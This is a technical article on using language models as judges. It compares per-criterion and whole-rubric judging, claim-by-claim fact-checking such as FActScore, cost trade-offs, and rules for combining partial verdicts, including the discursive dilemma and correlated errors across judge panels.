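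Individual verdicts changed much more than accuracy did, as they do in batches of unrelated items. Switching methods changed 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. As a baseline, Rao and Callison-Burch sent a tenth of the whole-rubric requests a second time, and 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of those verdicts changed. On the essays and replies in those requests, switching methods changed more verdicts than rerunning did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The runs of the two methods were eight days apart, so updates to the hosted models may account for part of the difference.

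### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once, so none of the explanations below is certain.

| Experiment | Judges | Source of the labels | Accuracy with one criterion per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4.1 | Other models, with a human check of a sample | 7 to 12 points higher |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* | Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-OSS-20B | Majority of three stronger models | Higher in seven of eight settings |
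| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Human raters | Two significant changes in 27, both lower |

Stronger judges seem to be less affected by seeing a whole rubric at once. Putting the criteria in one prompt affected GPT-OSS-20B much less than Qwen2.5-3B, and the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch used are newer than the others in the table. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 gained more from splitting than the weaker Qwen2.5-32B. None of the three experiments tested a company's most capable current model both ways.

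Another possible explanation is that Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek all reason before they answer, so they can consider every criterion before they write the first verdict. That should weaken the influence of earlier verdicts. But in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, writing out reasons raised accuracy without narrowing the gap between the methods. Longer reasoning might narrow it, but Rao and Callison-Burch varied the amount of reasoning only with one criterion per call, so their results don't show whether it would.

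The effect of splitting does not clearly depend on the number of criteria. The lists that Pan and colleagues collected averaged 4.8 requirements, and the rubrics in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment averaged 4.9, though the requirements that Pan and colleagues kept came mostly from longer lists. When their judges wrote out reasons, splitting helped least with instructions from system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot), by 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, even though many of these instructions came from lists of about ten. It helped most with instructions spread over a conversation, by 15.9 and 25.6 points, although those lists were generally shorter. The longest rubrics in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment had ten criteria for judging a dialogue, and whole-rubric judging changed accuracy on these by 0.0, -2.6 and +3.0 points. With only 25 dialogues, these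 results rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

Ambiguity probably matters more. As with batches of items, small influences mostly tip close decisions, and Pan and colleagues selected for such cases, while Rao and Callison-Burch left the easy ones in. On Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry and medical checklists, where the judge only had to say whether a reply met a requirement, 86% to 97% of verdicts were the same under both methods. On the essay traits, where the judge chose among five levels, only 61% to 83% were the same. More levels make disagreement more likely in any case, but vague traits such as "phraseology" also leave more room for the surrounding text to influence a rating.

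Both experiments that favoured splitting took most of their labels from other models, while Rao and Callison-Burch used human ratings. Agreement with stronger models is a reasonable test, but those models may share the judge's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants verdicts that match those of human experts, at least for clear criteria and short rubrics.

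### Do judges neglect a long list?

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge with many requirements to check is more likely to miss some of them. That would explain their results, but they did not test it separately from other explanations.

The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested almost never skipped entries. Luna and Gemini returned every verdict for all 1,021 rubrics. Apart from five requests that failed entirely, DeepSeek left out one verdict and gave one twice. A judge may still evaluate an entry only superficially before writing its verdict.

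The judges wrote less reasoning per criterion when they saw the whole rubric. Luna wrote about 100 tokens of reasoning per verdict with separate calls and 51 with whole rubrics. Gemini went from about 596 to 391, and DeepSeek from 789 to 521. Some of this reduction is harmless, since a judge that has worked out what an essay says doesn't need to do so again for the next trait. If the amount of reasoning reflects effort, separate calls increased the effort these judges put into each criterion, but did not make them more accurate overall.

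In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, whole-rubric judging made Qwen2.5-3B accept more criteria at every position, but the increase was larger in the early and middle parts of the rubric than near the end. This pattern doesn't fit simple neglect either, because a judge that lost focus as it went down the list should change its verdicts most near the end. Influence from earlier verdicts also explains it poorly, because there are few earlier verdicts at the start. The small model may have become more lenient when given the whole list.

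The case for splitting a judgment to make a model check each criterion carefully is therefore strongest for small models and disputed criteria. A developer using a recent reasoning model to judge the ibuprofen reply has little reason to expect twelve separate calls to be more accurate on plain criteria such as "warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". A criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" is a better candidate for its own call, though checking both methods against a few dozen human ratings first would be worthwhile.

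### What separate calls cost

Using one call per criterion increases the cost by less than it increases the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests, and the cost was 1.82 times as high for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure is less reliable because different hosting companies served the two runs at different prices. At DeepSeek's own list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

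The main reason is that most of the cost comes from the judges' output, which includes an explanation for each criterion under either method. The cost ratio grows as the rubric gets longer. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on medical replies with two criteria each, and 2.47 times as much on dialogues with ten.

Caching could probably reduce the difference further. In these runs, the criterion came before the reply in each prompt, so calls about the same reply shared only the general instructions at the start, and the judge's provider charged the full price for the reply every time. Putting the reply before the criterion would let the cache cover the reply too, which would save the most when a long document is judged on many criteria.

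A failed request also loses fewer verdicts when each criterion has its own call. With DeepSeek, nine failed separate calls lost nine verdicts, while five failed whole-rubric requests lost 24.

The costs can be much higher when one call could cover a very long list. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) checked web pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set out what a page must do to be usable by people with disabilities. They took 250 pairs of a page and a guideline from expert audits of library and publishing sites, and the experts had reported a problem in 78. One method gave a model a screenshot and a structured description of the page, and covered all the guidelines in three calls. Another used a separate call for each of the 250 pairs. Both also gave the model automatic hints about possible problems.

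| Method | Estimated cost | Reported problems found (of 78) | Other problems flagged | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls per page | $7.29 | 58 | 33 | 0 |
| One call per guideline | $14.98 | 46 | 28 | 92 |

The separate calls cost about twice as much but covered only the 250 combinations of guideline and page in the test, while the three grouped calls covered all 1,200 (50 guidelines on each of 24 pages). At the same price per call, checking all 1,200 separately would cost about $72, roughly ten times as much as the grouped method.

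The separate calls found fewer problems because the model often declined to decide. Its prompt explicitly allowed it to answer "undetermined", and the prompt for the grouped calls did not, so splitting alone may not have caused the abstentions. Where the model decided, the two methods were almost equal, with the separate calls finding 46 of 51 reported problems and the grouped calls finding 45. Each grouped call averaged about 17 guidelines, so even a fairly long list did not lead to obvious neglect.

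Some abstentions were sensible. One guideline forbids parts of a page that a person using only a keyboard can enter but not leave, and a screenshot can't show whether that happens. The separate calls abstained on all seven pages tested for this, while the grouped calls missed both of the real problems. But the separate calls abstained on 27 reported problems, and the grouped calls found 13 of them. An auditor who plans to check every undecided case by hand may prefer a judge that abstains, though that would mean checking 92 of the 250 cases.

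## Breaking an answer into claims

In claim-by-claim checking, a model breaks an answer into short factual statements, called claims, and checks each against a source. The claims come from the answer itself, whereas a rubric sets out in advance what a good answer must contain. Claim-by-claim checking therefore finds false statements in a mostly accurate text but misses facts that the answer leaves out.

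### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model extracts the claims. "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and irritate the stomach, especially at its higher doses" might become "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" and "The risk is greater at its higher doses".
2. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The third claim has to name the drug and the risk.
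3. A search finds passages in a trusted source, and a model decides whether they support the claim.
4. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

The best-known version is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FACTSCORE*. It has no separate rewriting step, which later systems added. The test material was biographies written by chatbots, with Wikipedia as the source. For a response y with a list of claims A, the score is

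f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ I[the source supports a],

where the sum runs over every claim a in A, and I is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. When people did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues chose units smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but medical advice fits them less well because "ibuprofen is sold without a prescription" would count as much as "ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril".

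Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. For each chatbot, the best automatic version came within 2 points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. These scores are averages, so a close match doesn't show that the individual verdicts were accurate. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a statistical check, but its errors were mostly unsupported claims it accepted, which inflated the score. The smaller model with the check made errors in both directions, and they largely cancelled out for two of the three chatbots.

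### Every claim true, half the content missing

Suppose a reference answer to the ibuprofen question contains four points: the drug can raise blood pressure, it can cause stomach bleeding, it can harm the kidneys when taken with lisinopril, and the man should ask a pharmacist first. The source supports all eight claims in a reply, but those claims cover only the first two points. The reply's precision is 8/8, or 100%, and its coverage is 2/4, or 50%.

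Suppose the chatbot adds both missing points and one false statement about dosage. Ten of the reply's eleven claims are supported, so its precision falls to 91% while its coverage rises to 100%. FActScore ranks the first reply higher. A patient might be better off with the second, depending on how dangerous the false statement is.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and ignores recall (coverage). One of their examples is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession. Ignoring recall can also affect comparisons between models. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so Alpaca's contained roughly 7 supported claims and Vicuna's 18. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average number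 of claims and the share of prompts a model declines to answer. Those figures would show whether a model writes very little, but would not reveal that a long answer omits the important part.

### Which text the judge breaks up

A judge could instead break the reference into claims and look for each one in the answer. Zhang tested four designs: listing the answer's claims, listing the reference's claims, listing both, and using a whole rubric for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail with no list of claims. Each design used a single call per answer, so the experiment isolates the effect of what the judge breaks up. It can't show whether giving each claim its own call would help or hurt.

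Each of the three datasets had 200 questions with two candidate answers each, making 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference, which the judge should label "supported". In TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, the other candidate was wrong and the right label was "unsupported". In ASQA and in QAMPARI, where each question has a list of answers, the other candidate contained only the first half of the expected answers, and the right label was "partially supported". Every design got at least 94% of the exact copies right, so most of the differences between designs come from the other 200 rows.

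| Dataset | What the judge lists | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Candidate's claims | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 285 |
| TruthfulQA | Nothing (whole rubric) | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 292 |
| TruthfulQA | Reference's claims | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 286 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 378 |
| ASQA | Candidate's claims | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 475 |
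| ASQA | Nothing (whole rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 410 |
| ASQA | Reference's claims | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 526 |
| ASQA | Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 701 |
| QAMPARI | Candidate's claims | 97.5% | 92.8% | 95.3% | 676 |
| QAMPARI | Nothing (whole rubric) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 420 |
| QAMPARI | Reference's claims | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 701 |
| QAMPARI | Both | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 981 |

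On ASQA, the whole rubric beat listing the candidate's claims by 7.25 to 15.5 points and used 65 to 81 fewer tokens per call. Those ranges include a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, which ran only these two designs. Listing the reference's claims beat the whole rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points but used 28 to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, the whole rubric was already almost perfect, so listing the reference's claims gained almost nothing and used 63 to 69% more tokens.

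One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the first date. When Opus 4.6 listed the candidate's claims, it returned "supported". When it worked from the whole rubric or the reference's claims, it identified the missing date.

On TruthfulQA, all four judges scored 0.5 to 3.25 points higher when they listed the candidate's claims than when they used the whole rubric, though the difference was significant only for Gemini and Sonnet. One candidate answer states that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference says it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labeled this answer "partially supported" under the whole rubric but correctly rejected it after listing the claims. Zhang suggests that checking claim by claim helps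 a judge detect contradictions, but did not test this explanation separately.

A small control experiment may help explain why listing the candidate's claims did so badly on ASQA. Zhang gave judges the whole rubric but had them fill in the output form from the claim-listing design, which has fields for supported and unsupported claims but none for missing content. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 got 80% right this way, compared with 88% for the ordinary rubric and 78% for listing the candidate's claims. GPT-4.1 got 62%, compared with 72% and 58%. Most of the loss therefore appeared even when judges weren't told to break up the answer. The form itself may have drawn their attention away from omissions, although with only 50 answers, each one changes the score by two points.

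These rankings also assume that an incomplete answer deserves a lower label. Someone who asks when construction of a bridge started may not care about the arch. On the 60 answers that Zhang also labelled by a looser standard, the order of the designs reversed for all three judges, not only for GPT-4.1:

| What the judge lists | Correct out of 60, strict labels | Correct out of 60, looser labels |
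|---|---|---|
| Candidate's claims | 48–53 | 54–55 |
| Nothing (whole rubric) | 50–55 | 52–53 |
| Reference's claims | 55–59 | 50–52 |

Under the looser labels, listing the candidate's claims beat using the whole rubric by only one or two answers, which is too few to recommend it. But a developer has to decide whether omissions count before choosing which text to break up.

### What a claim loses when it stands alone

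Extraction can also damage the claims it keeps. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but misjudged it after a model had split it. They found four kinds of error: missing context, ambiguity, too many redundant fragments, and changed meaning. In one example, a paragraph about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, says that its success will depend on several factors. FActScore's extraction method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations". Without the rest of the paragraph, a reader can't tell what the factor affects or which aircraft it concerns. VeriScore, a later method that extracts only verifiable claims, omitted the sentence.

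Replacing pronouns with names is not always enough to identify who a claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, the checker could accept it based on a document about another Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because most documents about her don't mention them.

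Gunjal and Durrett require a rewritten claim to mean on its own what it meant in the text (decontextuality) and to add as little as possible (minimality). Among rewrites that preserve the meaning, they define the best as the one that the most documents fully support. They first ask a model whether the name in a claim could refer to several people or things, and which detail would tell them apart. They then use a second prompt to add that detail.

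The test used 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% for three ways of rewriting them. On claims that people had labeled unsupported, rewriting raised accuracy from 22.4% to between 31.9% and 38.8%, so most of them still passed.

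The simplest rewriting prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but in a hand check of 25 claims, 56% of its rewrites contained unnecessary detail, compared with 24% for the two-step method. Unnecessary detail can cause a true claim to be judged unsupported. For example, if a model rewrites "The album was released in 2018" to say that it was a compilation album, a source that confirms only the year no longer supports the claim. In a test with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7 to 9.6% of claims, depending on the rewriting prompt.

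A rewrite can also introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but that the original text supported fewer of them, partly because VeriScore sometimes added context that the text didn't contain. *TriQua* instead extracts a basic fact and attaches its qualifiers, such as a time or a condition. Qualifiers matter a lot in medical advice. "Ibuprofen is usually safe for a few days if you don't take blood-pressure drugs" is reasonable, but dropping the condition would mislead the man who takes lisinopril.

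### True claims that mislead together

Careful rewriting can't preserve the relations between claims, because a checker that checks claims one at a time never compares them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that chatbots sometimes combine true facts about different people with the same name into one false biography. FActScore accepts each fact in such a biography. When they adapted the score to account for ambiguous names, four widely used open models scored over 10% lower.

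The order of events can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell the events of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a different order. In one story, Mike's violence comes before the breakup and before Amy goes out with John. In the reordered version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike.

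FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 0.50 on these stories, no better than guessing. Methods that split the text into sentences scored 0.52 to 0.57. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.64 when it judged the whole text in one call, which is still poor, and its score fell to 0.59 when only a few events had changed places. Evidently, a model can be given the whole text and still misjudge how its parts fit together.

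Formal methods for fact-checking have the same limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that splitting a text into claims may preserve its truth but not what a reader would infer from it.

### When splitting helps a fact-checker

Splitting a text into claims might make a checker more accurate when the whole text is either true or false. Hu and colleagues tested this with several ways of extracting claims and several checkers, comparing each combination with a single check of the unsplit text.

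Splitting single Wikipedia statements of about 34 tokens into claims lowered the balanced accuracy of MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%. AlignScore, a much weaker checker, went from 54.8% to between 52.2% and 56.9%. On longer chatbot responses, GPT-4o-mini went from 65.3% to between 57.9% and 67.3%. For AlignScore and GPT-4o-mini, the method used to extract the claims could by itself determine whether splitting helped.

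Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k₀ and the average claim has a lower complexity k₁. Let e be the chance that a faulty search spoils one check, and E the combined error from extracting the claims and searching for each of them. Splitting then changes accuracy by

A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e).

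Suppose e is 5% and E is 12%. A strong checker that is 90% accurate on the original and 93% accurate on single claims falls from 85.5% to 81.8% overall. A weak checker that is 65% accurate on the original and 80% accurate on single claims rises from 61.8% to 70.4%. These numbers are illustrative because Hu and colleagues did not measure E.

They tested the prediction that longer texts benefit more from splitting. They joined sentences to make texts of one to nine sentences, then split each text into a fixed number of claims. They measured F1, which weights precision and recall equally. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, but fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no larger than the number of sentences.

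Correcting the extracted claims also helped. When GPT-4o corrected the errors it found in FActScore's claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the longer chatbot responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, so much of the harm in that case came from errors in extraction.

Other experiments show how much depends on the evidence:

- *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked claims separately, at two to four times the time and cost.
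- *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with numerical claims, especially partly correct ones, and attributes the gain to better searches.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a benefit only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every claim did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy.
- *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that accuracy fell when a system broke statements into slots such as who, what and when. Using complete claims instead recovered most of the loss on short statements.

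Splitting therefore most plausibly helps by improving the search for evidence on a long or mixed text, where one query would miss some of it. Hu and colleagues used checkers from 2024 or earlier. If their explanation is right, today's stronger models should gain even less accuracy from splitting short statements. A list of claims can still be worth making for an editor who needs to know which statement to correct.

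### Checking precision and coverage separately

The simplest way to catch missing content is to run two checks. The first checks whether each claim in the answer appears in the source, which measures precision. The second checks whether each required point from a reference appears in the answer, which measures coverage. A rubric criterion such as "warns about kidney damage" is a coverage check written by hand.

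Keeping the two results separate seems to matter. Zhang's fourth design listed the claims of both texts but asked for one verdict. On ASQA, it was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate than listing only the reference's claims, and it used more tokens than any other design. Separate scores, such as the first ibuprofen reply's 100% and 50%, also show whether an answer is wrong or merely incomplete, which a single label can't do.

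The accuracy of a coverage judgment depends on the list of required points. Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write 100 new answers to ASQA questions. Judges that listed the reference's claims accepted only 19 to 36% of the answers as fully supported. Nobody had checked whether the answers were complete, so many of these rejections may be right, but some ASQA references contain background that the question didn't ask for. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) divides a reference into scoring points and weights them by importance, so omitting a minor point lowers the score less.

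Neither check would catch the reordered stories, which contain all the right events and no false ones. Zheng and colleagues add a third check, which compares the order of events in the text with the order in the source. It improved on existing claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by more than 8%. But a check like this works only for relations the developer thought to test. In the ibuprofen reply, a check on the order of events would miss the important relation, which is between the advice and the drug the man already takes.

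## Combining partial verdicts into one

A developer who wants to know what is wrong with a reply can read precision and coverage as two separate numbers. But choosing between replies, passing a student or ranking models requires a single result, so it needs an aggregation rule. Even if the rule is one line of code, choosing it involves judgments about quality, because it determines how much one failure counts and whether a strength elsewhere can make up for it.

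### Four rules, four winners

Suppose a judge has scored four replies to the ibuprofen question from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the interaction with lisinopril | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Explains side effects | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Suggests alternatives | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Clear wording | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
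| Suitable tone | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Each reply wins under one of these rules:

- With a plain average, A wins with 7.2. B gets 6.6, D 6.4 and C 6.0.
- With a weighted average, B wins with 8.1. A gets 7.3, C 6.0 and D 4.3.
- If a reply must score at least 5 on everything, only C passes.
- If each criterion casts one vote for the reply that scores highest on it, D wins by three votes to one each for A and B.

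D wins the vote even though it barely mentions the drug the man already takes, because a vote counts which reply leads on each criterion, not by how much. A developer could also give the scores to a final model call and ask for the best reply. That call might choose any of the four, and nobody could look up the rule it followed.

Rubric graders mostly use weighted sums. If vₖ is 1 when a reply meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights wₖ add up to 1, the score is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses a weighted sum, with weights set by human annotators. Under its scoring, failing an important requirement lowers a report's score but can't by itself make the report fail.

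Weights can express how important a criterion is, as in that benchmark, or how reliable its verdict is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects to the common practice of weighting all criteria equally, because a doubtful verdict on tone then has as much influence as a near-certain verdict on length. The two uses of weights conflict when the most important criterion is also the hardest to judge, as the interaction with lisinopril may be.

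Adjusting the weights may not be worth much effort. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed and combined them under four weighting schemes. Depending on the scheme, the combined score picked the better of two responses in 72.2 to 73.2% of cases with one judge and 71.3 to 73.3% with another. The scheme probably made little difference because responses that do well on one criterion often do well on the others, so most weights produce the same order. The rule matters more for uneven replies like the four above. All four schemes let strengths offset weaknesses, so the result doesn't extend to a rule under which one failure is decisive.

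### Three judges and two premises

When several judges assess the same criteria, the developer must also decide whether to combine verdicts across judges or across criteria first. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager showed in 1986 that the order can reverse a verdict. In their example, a court may hold a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
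|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes on the conclusion. The outcomes differ even though each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings, because the judges disagree about the facts. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

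In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed that the problem extends to any group that votes on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three reject the plan.

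Three model judges that check a reply against two required criteria can produce the same table as the court. Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. When both premises are true and the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion 70%. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises leads to a wrong verdict of liable 9% of the time and voting on the conclusion 7%.

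Averaging avoids the reversal because averaging each judge's weighted score gives the same number as averaging the judges' scores on each criterion and then applying the weights. The conflict arises when someone turns opinions into a yes or no before combining them.

### The impossibility theorem

Replacing the majority vote with some other voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when a group judges two separate propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"):

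- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- The group's judgments are also complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them (collective rationality).
- Every person counts equally (anonymity).
- The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and the same method applies to every proposition (systematicity).

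The usual ways out each give up one condition. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reviews them.

Majority voting works if the judges can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on every proposition. Model judges that differed only in strictness would fit this pattern, but judges that notice different flaws would not.

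A group can also let one judge decide, which gives up anonymity, or accept only what a large majority supports, which leaves some questions open. The court would need a majority larger than two thirds. With three judges that means unanimity, so the court in the table would leave every question open.

List thinks the most promising option is to drop the requirement that each proposition be decided on its own. Voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion does this, and so does a program that takes a majority on each criterion and then checks whether the reply met them all. But this lets a judge manipulate the result. Judge 3, who thinks the defendant isn't liable, could get that verdict by falsely denying the breach as well.

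Another method chooses the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' answers. In the court's case, this produces a three-way tie between the judges' own sets, so the court would still need a tiebreaker.

The theorem doesn't affect a single judge that gives one verdict per criterion, which is how many rubric graders work. It becomes relevant when a developer adds more models, or runs the same model several times, and combines their verdicts by vote.

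### Ten criteria at 95% accuracy

Even a single judge's small errors can add up. Suppose a reply must meet ten criteria, and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of replies. If it always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the figure is 95%. If it never gets more than one wrong per reply, the figure is 50%.

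If errors are independent, the judge fails 40% of the replies that meet all ten criteria, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail a reply, but it passes only 3% of those that miss exactly one. If the developer lets replies pass with nine of the ten criteria, 91% of the replies that meet all ten pass, but so do about 65% of those that miss one.

Real judges may well be less accurate than 95%. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports from three AI systems. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 21.5%, and at least one model was right less than 90% of the time. A judge that is right 89% of the time gets ten independent verdicts all correct in 31% of cases.

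Qian and colleagues measured this more directly by editing responses to violate known criteria. Two judges checked each criterion separately and identified exactly the right set of violations in only 12 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the kind of edit.

### Correlated errors in averages and votes

Correlated errors help an all-must-pass rule but hurt an average. If k verdicts each have variance s² and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For a perfect reply judged on ten criteria at 95% accuracy, the average score is 95 out of 100 whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, rises from about 7 points with independent errors to 22 with perfectly correlated ones. Averaging also can't remove an error that goes in the same direction on every criterion, such as general leniency.

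In the audit of Brazilian essays described earlier, giving each skill its own call roughly halved the typical correlation between a judge's errors. If separate calls don't change the accuracy on each criterion, they should therefore make an average more stable but make a verdict that requires every criterion to pass less reliable.

Correlation makes voting less effective, just as it does averaging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If k votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. The nine models' votes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

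The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the same models made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2%.

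Human annotators also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But on a task with clearer answers, choosing the better of two responses, nine votes were still worth only about two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, since at a correlation of 0.39 even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

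### Adding grades or asking a model to combine them

Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, compared two ways of combining grades into a relevance label, a fixed formula and a final model call. A model first graded how well a passage answered a search query on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, each from 0 to 3 and in a separate call. The formula added the four grades and converted the total into a label: 3 for a total of 10 to 12, 2 for 7 to 9, 1 for 5 or 6, and 0 for anything lower. The final call read the query, passage and four grades before choosing a label.

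For the query "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?", a passage that warned against overcooking lobster tails received grades of 1, 2, 2 and 2. The sum of 7 gives a label of 2, which matches the labels from the final call and the human assessor. The formula can change what the grades mean. A grade of 1 stands for "marginally relevant", but a passage with four 1s totals 4 and counts as irrelevant. Farzi chose the cut-offs to match human labels on a separate set of passages.

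Neither the final call nor the sum was consistently better at producing labels that ranked search engines in the same order as human labels did. Across 36 comparisons, which also included earlier methods, the final call came first or tied for first in 14 and the sum in 15. On the main measure, which takes the degree of relevance into account, the two rules' agreement with the human order differed only slightly, by at most 0.04 on Kendall's tau and about 0.01 on Spearman's correlation, both of which measure how well two orders match.

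The rules differed far more on mean average precision, which treats each passage as either relevant or irrelevant and so depends heavily on which passages pass the cutoff. For one model and one set of queries, Spearman's correlation was 0.35 with the final call and 0.67 with the sum. Both rules combined the same grades, so the whole difference came from the rule.

Poor individual labels can also produce a good ranking of search engines. On the main test set, the smaller Llama model's final call gave 2,213 of 4,412 passages a 2, while people gave only 808 a 2. The model's labels still ranked the search engines in nearly the same order as the human labels did, probably because its leniency raised every engine's score by a similar amount.

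### Whole ratings against combined ratings

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of judgment with people's overall ratings of student essays on three topics and chatbot responses to detailed instructions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B gave either one overall rating or a verdict on each criterion in a separate call. The table shows agreement as Kendall's tau when both kinds of prompt included three worked examples.

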